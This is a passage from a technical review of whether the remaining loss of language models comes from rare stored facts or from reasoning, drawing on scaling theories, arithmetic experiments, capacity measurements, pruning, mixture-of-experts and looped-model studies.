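A model can also learn text late simply because it has seen little of it. Chinese tokens had slightly later learning times than English ones, though Chinese presumably takes no more reasoning. The researchers suggest that the cause may be how the tokenizer splits Chinese, the balance of the two languages in the training text, or the greater rarity of some Chinese words and patterns. Any of these could also delay the learning of code or reasoning data.

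The kind of text, the rarity of a token and the length of context it needs are also correlated. Code, for example, contains many unusual tokens and many long-range dependencies, since a program may use a variable hundreds of tokens after defining it. The researchers sorted tokens by only one property at a time. Testing whether inference itself delays learning would require comparing tokens that are equally common, come from the same kind of text and need equally long contexts, but differ in whether a reader has to work them out.

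Tokens that the model never learned also complicate the results. The researchers identify a group whose loss did not drop during the period they observed. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an obscure name in a history book may well belong to this group. If the averages leave out such tokens, the model will appear to have learned books early, because the tokens it would have learned last are missing. The averages would also omit the hardest steps in the reasoning data for the same reason. It is hard to guess how the order would change with a stronger model, and the unlearned tokens are the ones that matter for a strong model's last bits.

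### Later in training or only in a larger model?

The paper presents evidence for the learning-time spectrum along all three axes, but its appendix on the order of learning doesn't name the axis it used. The appendix refers to what happens "during training" and to a late phase of it, which suggests the axis was training steps. If so, the order comes from following a model of fixed size as it read more text.

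More text and a larger network could help with different things. Further training gives a model more encounters with each rare name. A larger network can store more names and, if it also has more layers, carry out longer calculations before predicting a token. Some inferences might therefore be out of reach for a small model however long it trains. Tokens that depend on them would be learned late as model size increases, and not at all as a small model trains longer. Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes make similar predictions once their average loss is the same, which suggests that tokens are learned in broadly the same order whether training or model size increases. This is weaker evidence about the few tokens that might need a deep network.

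The experiment was much smaller in scale than the training of current models. Its longest run used about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so they may have used up to 37,000 times as many. Kimi K3, an openly available model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi, more than 450 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. That largest model was also trained on only 10 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla.

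Frontier models therefore probably learned this experiment's late tokens early in their own training. The experiment measured the order in which small models improve, and applying its results to the last bits of a current model's loss assumes that the trend continues over several more orders of magnitude.

### Arithmetic with a known number of steps

Because ordinary text mixes difficulty with rarity, the researchers also trained a small model on artificial data where they could control both. They used Mano, a task from *Physics of Language Models* (2025). Each example is an expression built from addition, subtraction and multiplication, with all results taken modulo 23 (the remainder after division by 23). The model must give the answer as a single token, without writing intermediate steps.

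An expression with three operations might have the form (a × b) + (c − d), as in an example from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). With the numbers 7, 5, 4 and 9, the product is 35, which is 12 modulo 23, and the difference is −5, which is 18. Adding 12 and 18 gives 30, so the answer is 7. The model has to recall the relevant entries from three 23-by-23 tables and combine them in the right order. The task's designer describes it as a test of manipulating stored knowledge, and it does combine a small set of facts with a chain of inference.

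The model trained on 51.2 million examples, split equally among expressions of one to ten operations. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. For most answers, the loss started near 3.14 nats, the level for guessing evenly among the 23 possible numbers, stayed there, and then dropped towards zero. When the researchers aligned these drops by learning time, a single shape accounted for about 86 percent of the variation among them. The total loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law, as expected when easy and hard examples are equally common.

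This is the study's best evidence that inference is learned late because it is difficult. The model saw as many expressions with ten operations as with one, so a shortage of long examples doesn't explain why it learned them later. It also had to calculate the long ones, because there are far too many possible expressions with ten operations to memorize. By comparison, there are only 1,587 different expressions with one operation, and each must have come up about 3,200 times.

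However, the claim about the last bits depends on whether models learn hard inferences after rare facts, and the experiment included no rare facts. The only facts the model needed were the 1,587 table entries, which it used constantly. The experiment therefore shows that the model learns an eight-step calculation after a two-step one, but not whether it would learn either before or after a surname that appears twice in a trillion tokens.

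In a second run, the researchers made long expressions rarer, so that those with ten operations were a hundred times less common than those with one. The model still learned short expressions before long ones. For the 5,955 test examples that both models learned within the observed period, the rank correlation between learning times in the two runs was 0.87. Agreement was weakest among the examples learned late, so learning times are least reliable for the kind of token in dispute.

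### What happens when the mix of data changes

The researchers next asked whether knowing the learning times could speed up training. They trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of ordinary training text. They ranked passages by the fraction of tokens the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then restarted training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The loss on the unchanged test text fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

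Learning times therefore carry information about what a model is ready to learn. But the researchers chose passages by timing alone, regardless of whether they contained facts or reasoning, so the gain doesn't favour either side of the share claim. It also has no bearing on the value claim, because they judged the result by loss.

In a version of the test with the arithmetic data, the researchers moved 10 percent of the sampling from expressions the model had learned early to those it was about to learn. They did this at three points in training, and the model then reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, with the largest speed-up at the latest point. The individual drops in loss came sooner but were no bigger than before.

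More exposure can thus lead to earlier learning even when the task is pure calculation. When a token is learned depends partly on how often the training text includes the right kind of practice, so it is risky to infer that reasoning data is difficult because it is learned late. If developers add more reasoning data to the mix, those tokens may no longer be learned late.

In a further 10,000 steps of training, the researchers also replaced the answers in 5 percent of the examples with random wrong ones. When the wrong answers belonged to expressions that the original model had learned early, the new model lost some of what it had learned. When they belonged to expressions that the original model never learned, the change made almost no difference, so at that stage correct answers to very hard problems helped the model barely more than random numbers did.

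Tokens with exact answers can be mistaken for noise if they are judged only by their loss curves. Lin and colleagues suspected that tokens with persistently high loss were mostly noise, but the longest arithmetic expressions would have shown the same pattern.

### Measuring the share directly

The team has released the loss curves of a million tokens from its real-data experiments. Anyone who can match those curves to the surrounding text could use them to test the share claim, at least for a small model, but would still need labels for what it takes to predict each token.

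Readers could label the tokens without seeing the curves. They would try to predict each token from the text before it, first with plenty of time to think and then with an encyclopedia. A token would count as inference if thinking was enough, factual detail if the encyclopedia was needed, and noise if neither helped. Words copied from earlier in the passage should have their own label, since they would otherwise inflate the figure for inference. Many ordinary words would still be hard to classify, so it would be sensible to have several people label each token and to report how often they disagreed.

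The share of the remaining loss that falls on inference tokens at point a would then be

$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{inference}} \Delta_i\,[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))]}{\sum_{\text{all } i} \Delta_i\,[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))]}$$

Each term is the part of a token's drop in loss that is still to come. Early in training, S(a) would be close to the inference tokens' share of the total drop. If reasoning is learned last, S(a) should rise during training, and the share claim holds only if it passes one half. A flat or falling curve would support the rival view.

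If the drops are of similar size, labeling a random sample of 2,000 late tokens, rather than all million tokens, would be enough to measure a share of around 10 percent to within one or two percentage points. Comparing inference tokens with other tokens of the same frequency, from the same kind of text, would also help separate the effect of difficulty from that of rarity.

The formula covers only drops in loss during the run, so it measures what the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned late but leaves out tokens it never learned. To include those tokens, researchers could run a much stronger current open model on the same passages and use its lower loss to estimate how much further the loss on each token could fall. They would have to compare whole words, because the two models would probably split the text differently.

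## Theories of the rare tail: facts and skills in one queue

The late tokens in the Xiaohongshu experiment were mostly rare, and many came from reasoning data and code. We would expect both results if a model learns things, whether facts or methods, in order of how often they help it predict. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of scaling on this idea. In this theory, a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces called quanta. One piece might retrieve a fact and another might carry out an algorithm, and the theory treats the two alike.

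### From a queue to a power law

The theory makes three assumptions. A network has either learned a piece or not. It learns the most useful pieces first, so greater scale takes it further down a fixed list. And the frequencies with which the pieces help follow a power law, so that the piece at rank k helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

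where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest version, each token relies on exactly one piece. Its loss is b before the network learns that piece and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n pieces, its average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the share of tokens that rely on a piece the model has not yet learned. Replacing it with an integral gives the power law on the right.

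For example, suppose α is 0.35, close to the exponent for parameters in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, and each token's loss falls from 3 nats to 1.

| Pieces learned | Tokens per use of the latest piece | Tokens relying on an unlearned piece | Loss above the floor in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,700 | 16.5% | 0.329 |
| 1,000 | 39,000 | 7.4% | 0.147 |
| 10,000 | 870,000 | 3.3% | 0.066 |
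| 100,000 | 19 million | 1.5% | 0.029 |

Compared with the row above, each row has ten times as many pieces and 55 percent less loss above the floor, and its latest piece is 22 times rarer.

To get a law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every piece takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many pieces. For data, they assume that a network needs some fixed number of examples of each piece, so in this example it needs 22 times the data to learn ten times as many pieces. The exponent for data should therefore be α/(α+1), or 0.26 here, which is smaller than the exponent for parameters.

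Published exponents were too messy to confirm or refute this prediction, though Michaud and colleagues noted that those of Hoffmann and colleagues were slightly closer to it than to the rival prediction of equal exponents. The later refit removes that support, because its data exponent (0.366) is slightly larger than its parameter exponent (0.348), and the prediction requires it to be smaller.

### A toy problem and the Pythia models

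The theory works well on a problem designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks at once. Each input named a task and supplied 100 random bits, and the network had to say whether the sum of three of those bits, a different three for each task, was odd or even. Task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks came up far more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each task stayed level for a while and then dropped, earlier for the more common tasks. A task a hundred times rarer than another took about 42 times as many training steps to learn, whereas the theory had predicted a hundred times as many.

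All 500 tasks were equally hard, so only frequency could affect the order in which the model learned them. In the Xiaohongshu team's arithmetic experiment, expressions of every length were equally common, and the model learned the short ones first. A realistic queue must therefore depend on difficulty as well as frequency, but the theory includes only frequency.

Results on ordinary text are also less clear-cut than on the toy problem. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that tokens of the first kind depend on one piece and tokens of the second kind on many. They concede that a simpler explanation might be that learning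 is gradual and has no separate pieces. Some of the sudden drops could also be due to chance, since they had only one model of each size.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed, from a more basic model of data. In that model, networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel. Facts and skills of similar rarity would then improve together over a long stretch of scaling, rather than one after another in a queue.

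Tokens that depend on several pieces are a problem for the share claim. To predict "1905" in the sentence about Einstein, a model might first learn that a year often follows "in", then that Einstein published famous papers in 1905, and finally how to add an age to a birth year. Each step would lower the loss on that token, so labeling it "fact" or "inference" would attribute the whole drop to only one of the three causes.

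### Looking for the pieces

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the pieces inside a model. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's prediction of that token. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. They chose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with more than 90 percent confidence and could not have copied from earlier in the passage, then grouped them by gradient similarity, typically into 400 clusters.

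Most clusters contained instances of one predicted token, usually predicted for the same reason. One more abstract cluster contained many different numbers, each the next in a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on simple short stories, one cluster held the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another held nouns that had already appeared in the story. A stock phrase and a counting rule thus each formed a cluster, as the theory predicts.

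But a very small model already predicted all of these tokens almost perfectly, so they come from the front of the queue, and we can't tell from them what the tail contains. The method needs a model that has already learned the piece being studied, so it is hard to apply to the last bits of the strongest model's loss.

Michaud and colleagues used the cluster sizes as a numerical test. If the sizes reflect how often the model uses each piece, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of −(α+1). They expected −1.08 and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The same method gave −1.1 on the toy problem, where they knew the true slope was −1.4.

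The expected slope is itself doubtful, because it comes from an exponent of 0.083 that describes how the total loss of the Pythia models falls with size, but the theory applies the power law to the loss above the floor. Fits that include a floor give exponents near 0.35, which would imply a slope of −1.35. The measured −1.24 lies between the two predictions. The exponent also greatly affects the size of the tail. After a network has learned 100,000 pieces, the unlearned ones would still affect 37 percent of tokens with the smaller exponent, but only 1.5 percent with the larger.

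### One curve, many possible mixtures

Even if the theory is right, the scaling curve doesn't show what the pieces are. Suppose the model in the example has learned 10,000 pieces and has 0.066 nats of loss left above the floor. Suppose also that each remaining piece is either a fact or a skill, and that the two kinds are spread evenly along the tail.

| Skills among the remaining pieces | Loss left on facts | Loss left on skills |
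|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.007 |
| 70% | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The share claim is false in the first row and true in the second, yet both models have the same loss now and will at every later size. The mixture could also change along the tail, with skills concentrated early in the remaining queue and almost only facts after them. The loss curve would still be the same, so researchers have to measure the mixture some other way.

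One reason to expect mostly facts in the tail is that a model should learn widely applicable methods early, because they are useful often. Adding two-digit numbers, for example, helps to predict ages, prices, dates and football scores. The tail would still contain methods with narrow uses, such as a technique from one branch of algebra, among a vast number of surnames, street names and part numbers.

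This reasoning is weaker if pieces depend on one another. Michaud and colleagues modelled them as independent, but suggested that a hierarchy might make more sense. A model can't learn a method that builds on five others until it has learned all five, however useful the method would be. Some skills in the tail could then be broadly useful but learned late because the model lacked the prerequisites, and these matter most for the value claim.

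Usefulness also depends on how much a fact or skill lowers the loss each time it helps, not just on how often it helps. A fact that helps once in a million tokens and saves 6 nats each time lowers the average loss as much as a skill that helps three times in a million and saves 2. If inference tokens have larger drops in loss than other tokens, the skills behind them should move forward in the queue. The Xiaohongshu experiment did not settle whether their drops are larger.

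### Moving an ability up the queue

The order in which a model learns facts and skills depends on its training text, so developers can change that order by changing the text. Someone can accept that demanding abilities are deep in the tail of web text and still doubt that a bigger model is a sensible way to reach them.

Text that is hard for people is not always hard to predict. Mathematics textbooks use conventional wording, and each line of a proof restricts what can come next. A personal blog may change the subject without warning, mention the writer's friends by name and use odd words for no apparent reason. A good model often has lower perplexity on challenging mathematics and code than on casual web text. Chinchilla's loss, for instance, was half as high on code as on general web pages. This shows that high loss on a page is not a sign of intellectual depth. It doesn't show that the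 difficult tokens in code were easy to predict, because the average includes plenty of indentation and boilerplate.

On this view, models learn advanced mathematics late mainly because it is rare in their training data. A model trained on unfiltered web pages sees far more celebrity gossip and forum banter than research mathematics, and it can keep lowering its loss for a long time by predicting them better. It would eventually learn the mathematics, but only with an enormous amount of capacity and data.

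The example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a method of proof is useful once in 19 million tokens, which puts it at about rank 100,000. If a developer makes mathematical text 20 times as common, the method becomes useful about once in a million tokens, and its rank rises to roughly 11,000. A model with about a ninth of the capacity can now learn it, from a twentieth of the data. (This ignores the other mathematical pieces that move up at the same time and compete for the same places.)

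On this argument, then, Branwen is right that the tail contains deep reasoning and that lower loss on raw web text should keep improving a model's mathematics at least slightly. The disagreement is over how much useful ability a given reduction in loss adds. As models grow, a larger part of each improvement comes from predicting text that nobody wants a model to write, so the same reduction in loss brings less of what people do want. Lin and colleagues' results with Rho-1 fit this argument, since training on selected tokens made models much better at mathematics without making them bigger.

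Developers can use curation to add more of an ability only if they know they want it and can find or produce examples. Proofs of new theorems and complete, working software projects are rare in any collection of existing text, so developers have to generate examples with other models or pay experts to write them. Lack of exposure is also not the only obstacle, as the arithmetic experiment showed.

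The rare tail of a curated dataset contains different things from that of raw web pages. If curation causes a model to learn mathematics earlier, the model will learn something else later, perhaps the nicknames of minor celebrities. Whether the last bits encode reasoning may therefore depend on whether the model was trained on raw web pages or mostly on proofs and code.

### Learning to use more distant words

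*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* replaces the queue of skills with a queue of distances. With more data, a model learns to use words further back in the text. The researchers predicted the resulting scaling law from two measurements. One is how fast the entropy of the next token, H, falls as the number of known preceding tokens, n, increases. The other is how fast the statistical link between two tokens, C, weakens with the distance between them. Both roughly follow power laws:

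$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}, \qquad C(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

(This β is not the exponent in the fitted scaling law.) With P tokens of training text, random error in an estimate of C is about 1/√P. A link weaker than that is lost in the error, so the greatest distance at which a model can detect one grows as P^{1/(2β)}. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, then

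$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

| | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Growth in usable context from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.7 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.4 times |

The researchers then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The loss fell at about the predicted rates, although they had not fitted any constants to those curves. This test is more demanding than the one Michaud and colleagues could make, because the researchers could measure both exponents in the text much more precisely than anyone can count quanta. But it covered a small range, since even with all the data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context.

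According to this theory, late learning is learning to use distant context. This agrees with the Xiaohongshu team's finding about tokens that need long contexts, but in both cases it is unclear whether the model is reasoning or just repeating a name.

The theory doesn't account well for the tokens that either side cites most. Rare facts can depend on very short contexts. A model may use the last ten words expertly and still fail to predict "Tupelo" in a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born, because the two names rarely appeared together in its training data. The researchers confirmed that models quickly learn to use nearby words well, but they tested this on TinyStories, whose simple plots contain few such facts.

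The theory also has a different difficulty, with inference. It treats links between pairs of tokens as the signal a model can learn from, but a conclusion may depend on a combination of tokens without being linked to any one of them. Michaud's toy problem is an extreme case, since no single one of the three bits helps in guessing whether their sum is odd. The theory can therefore predict the average loss on these texts without showing how much of it comes from facts and how much from inference.

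### Learnable structure and its price

Finzi and colleagues asked how much there is to learn in a text for a learner with limited computing power. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the text within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is its expected total loss on the data X. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, their name for its learnable structure. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, or whatever looks random to a learner with that much computing power.

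Suppose a text mentions someone's birthday, without the year, which carries about 8.5 bits. If the birthday appears once, a program gains nothing by storing it, so it counts as randomness. If it appears ten times, storing it once saves about 76 bits, so it counts as structure. Similarly, a method that takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves 5 bits per use is worth including in the program only if it applies more than 2,000 times in the text.

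The quantization model leaves out how much capacity each fact or method takes up. If methods take up more room than facts, a model with limited capacity may store a fact it will use ten times before it learns a method it would use a thousand times. Skills would then sit further back in the queue than their frequency suggests. But unlike a stored birthday, which helps with only one person, one method can handle an unlimited number of problems that never recur exactly.

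Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Random keys and hashes give almost no area because the loss never falls, and very repetitive text gives little because the loss falls at once. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

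They compared web text, records of chess games and small images, training models of up to 160 million parameters. Structure was a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Web text had the most and images the least, with over 99 percent of the information in the images counting as random. They also derived a formula for larger datasets from the fitted scaling law. For unlimited computing power and a dataset of 𝒟 tokens, the structure per token is

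$$\frac{S_\infty}{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, B\, \mathcal{D}^{-\beta}$$

with B and β as in the law of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the refitted constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 0.05 nats of structure per token and 1.90 nats of apparent randomness. Structure is thus about 2.5 percent of the total, or 9 gigabytes. Even this may be too high, because the area method usually gives figures several times larger than the researchers' stricter one.

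The 9 gigabytes would include grammar, birthdays and methods of proof. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, whatever its content, so it can't settle the share claim. A geometry course could have the same epiplexity as a directory that a model is trained on many times.

They did test inference, however. They point out that a mystery writer can choose the culprit first and invent the clues afterwards, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require reasoning that writing it did not. To test this, they used a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of 32 zeros and ones. They hid some of the starting digits and trained a model to predict the row after four updates. The model had to infer the hidden digits from the first part of the answer to predict the rest. It eventually did as well as possible, but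 the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits. The puzzle was equally common in every run, so the delay came from the amount of inference, not rarity.

In a chess experiment that bears on the value claim, researchers trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to work out how the game might have reached that position. It led to higher loss but also to more learned structure. After further training on two new tasks, models from both formats did equally well at chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The models with higher loss had therefore learned something more useful for one of the tasks, so comparing loss between two datasets can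 be misleading even when they contain the same games.

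## Experiments that separate stored facts from reasoning

If extra capacity goes mostly into facts, shrinking a model should damage its recall before its reasoning, and two models with the same loss could differ in reasoning ability. Researchers have tested both predictions by changing how much a network can store and how much it computes. None of them measured the loss on tokens in ordinary text that require inference, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence about what share of the loss comes from those tokens.

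### Two bits per parameter

The number of facts a network can hold is easiest to measure when the experimenter knows exactly how much there is to store. In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that also produced the Mano arithmetic task, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, but a program chose the other details at random, so reasoning could not help a model predict them.

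There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one carries log₂ 67,200 = 16.0 bits. The city adds 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the subject 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the pronoun 1. That makes about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's loss on these details to calculate the minimum information its parameters must hold. Models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

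At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, enough for the details of nearly 300 million of the imaginary people. Allen-Zhu and Li think that capacity is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, although their comparison relies on a rough guess at how much knowledge those 20 billion words contain.

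Other methods give similar figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, citing an estimate of 3.6 by Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize, much as Branwen had expected.

Models trained on web text probably store less. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When a special token was placed in front of the useful passages, it fell by only a factor of two. A website's name might have the same effect in real training text.

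These figures can be used to roughly check the rival view. Suppose a developer doubles a model from 7 to 14 billion parameters and trains both versions on 15 trillion tokens. At 1 bit per parameter, the larger model can store 7 billion more bits of facts. If each fact comes up 100 times in the text, storing them saves 700 billion bits, or 0.032 nats per token. Under the refitted scaling law, the doubling should lower the loss by 0.039 nats.

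Rare facts could therefore account for about four fifths of the gain. If each fact came up only 30 times, they would account for a quarter of it, even if the model could still learn them equally well. A network has enough capacity for the rival view to be true, but the calculation doesn't show that models use their capacity this way.

### Removing parameters

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, reduced the capacity of trained models by pruning, which sets a chosen fraction of the weights to zero. They worked mainly with four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value.

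| Task | What it mainly tests | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Stored facts | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Stored facts | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant passage | Finding the answer in the passage | 50% |
| Natural Questions with a relevant passage | Finding the answer in the passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives a false answer | Following the passage instead of memory | 70% |
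| Sorting lists of numbers into classes after 32 examples | Working out a rule from examples | 60–70% |

Separately trained models of different sizes followed the same pattern. On questions without a passage, the OPT model with 13 billion parameters was more than 5 percent less accurate than the one with 30 billion. On questions with a passage, even a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5 percent of the largest model's accuracy.

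Jin and colleagues suggest that the space needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, while a single compact procedure can learn from any set of examples. This agrees with the capacity measurements. But they admit that no task completely isolates either ability, since a model always needs some stored knowledge of language and has to process the question.

Their tasks also required only short answers. A model that can work out a rule from 32 examples may still fail at a long calculation, and newer evidence suggests that long solutions are more fragile. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B while skipping a growing share of its neurons. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense held up reasonably well until 95 percent were skipped. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection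 of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, it dropped sharply when far fewer were skipped.

The researchers traced many of the failures to a few "critical tokens" where a small disturbance made the whole solution go wrong. This matches the value claim, in which a few tokens decide the outcome but barely affect the average loss. The experiment doesn't directly contradict Jin and colleagues, because skipping neurons reduces the computation spent on each token without deleting what the network has stored, and none of the five tests measured recall alone. But the result makes it risky to conclude from the pruning results that reasoning in general survives when a model shrinks.

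### More parameters or more text

A fixed amount of training compute can be used to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance for different kinds of task. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, then measured the loss on correct answers in 19 datasets of knowledge questions and programming tasks. Compared with the model that had the lowest loss on general text, the best model for knowledge questions was larger, and the best model for code was smaller and had trained on more text.

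The training mix, which was about 58 percent fact-rich text and 20 percent code, explained part of this difference. In further runs at the smallest budget, Roberts and colleagues varied these shares and found that the best model size for each skill rose with the amount of relevant text. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed the larger model. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

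The study used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. Code is an imperfect substitute, since much of a program is boilerplate. Still, at the smallest compute budget, changing the text used to measure loss changed the apparent best model size by more than 30 percent. That is hard to reconcile with treating loss as a single measure of ability.

A mixture-of-experts model can add storage without adding much computation. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In the biography experiments, models with 32 experts stored nearly as much information per parameter as ordinary models, within a factor of 1.3, though they used only 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token.

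Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and trained each model on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. As they added experts, the loss fell on both training and held-out text, and TriviaQA scores rose steadily. But on GSM8K and a variant of it, the loss on correct answers fell at first and then rose. GSM8K accuracy also stopped improving and in some cases declined.

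Extra capacity lowered the average loss but made some models worse at school mathematics. The best results came at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this corpus. Majority voting over 128 attempts and reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems both improved the scores, but scores still declined among the largest models. Programming tests gave a similar result.

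Nakamura and colleagues think that each expert sees too little text when there are many of them. Morris and colleagues' finding suggests a related possibility, that a model with spare capacity can keep memorizing solutions instead of learning a method. Repeated data may also have contributed. The models in the programming experiment saw their Python data four times, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models do better than ordinary ones when trained on fresh text but worse when the same text is repeated many times. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with more text, the best number of experts might be higher.

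A larger comparison suggests that adding storage doesn't generally hurt mathematics. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared an ordinary model with 4.1 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion parameters on each token and trained on 262 billion tokens. The larger model scored 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, against 33.0 for the smaller one, and its lead on GSM8K was even wider, at 58.4 against 35.5. The larger model had only about 10 training tokens per parameter, half the ratio that Nakamura and colleagues found best. A comparison of two models can't show whether an intermediate size would have done better still.

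### Equal loss, unequal reasoning

A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding storage. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped and ordinary models trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The main ordinary model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The puzzles in the last column involve following simple chains of assignments, such as working out d from a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

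| Model | Loss in nats | Questions from memory | Mathematics word problems | Assignment puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 2.00 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers | 2.10 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 2.07 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 2.00 | 12.5% | 36.4% | 57.2% |

The 12-layer model run twice did the same amount of computation as the 24-layer model with half as many parameters in its layers. Its loss was 0.07 nats higher and it recalled fewer facts, but it did better on the word problems. For the model in the last row, Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers but added a training penalty that made successive blocks of layers similar. This comparison is even cleaner because the model's loss was almost identical to the ordinary 24-layer model's. It solved 7 percentage points more of the word problems.

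They also plotted test scores against loss at many points during training. At the same loss, looped and ordinary models scored nearly the same on questions answered from memory, but looped models did better on word problems and on questions that came with a passage. Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that errors on TriviaQA followed training loss regardless of the number of experts, but models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics at equal loss.

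Individual scores in the looping study were erratic. With a weaker penalty, the score on the assignment puzzles fell to 42.5 percent, below the ordinary model's. A design that looped only the middle layers beat the 24-layer model on the puzzles but not on the word problems. The looped models' general advantage over models with the same number of parameters is better supported, since it appeared at all four sizes tested.

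Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, did not find the same advantage in reasoning. They did 116 training runs with models that looped a block of layers up to eight times, keeping the total depth at 20 layers. A 410-million-parameter model that looped four times had about the same loss as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. On word problems and simple reasoning tasks, looped and ordinary models differed by no more than the variation between runs. Looping also hurt performance on knowledge questions less than it hurt overall loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that loss mainly reflects stored facts.

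Their models may have been too weak for a difference in reasoning to appear. The largest took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train the 24-layer model. Schwethelm and colleagues consider the question about reasoning unresolved and suggest trying a training mix with more reasoning.

The evidence from artificial tasks is more consistent. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* repeated the biography experiment and measured about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. On Mano expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11 percent right, and running its layers four times raised that to 92 percent. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which uses the same amount of computation as the looped one, got 35 percent right. *CHASE* (2026) reports that looped versions of Mamba, which is not a transformer, also do better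 than unlooped ones with the same number of parameters.

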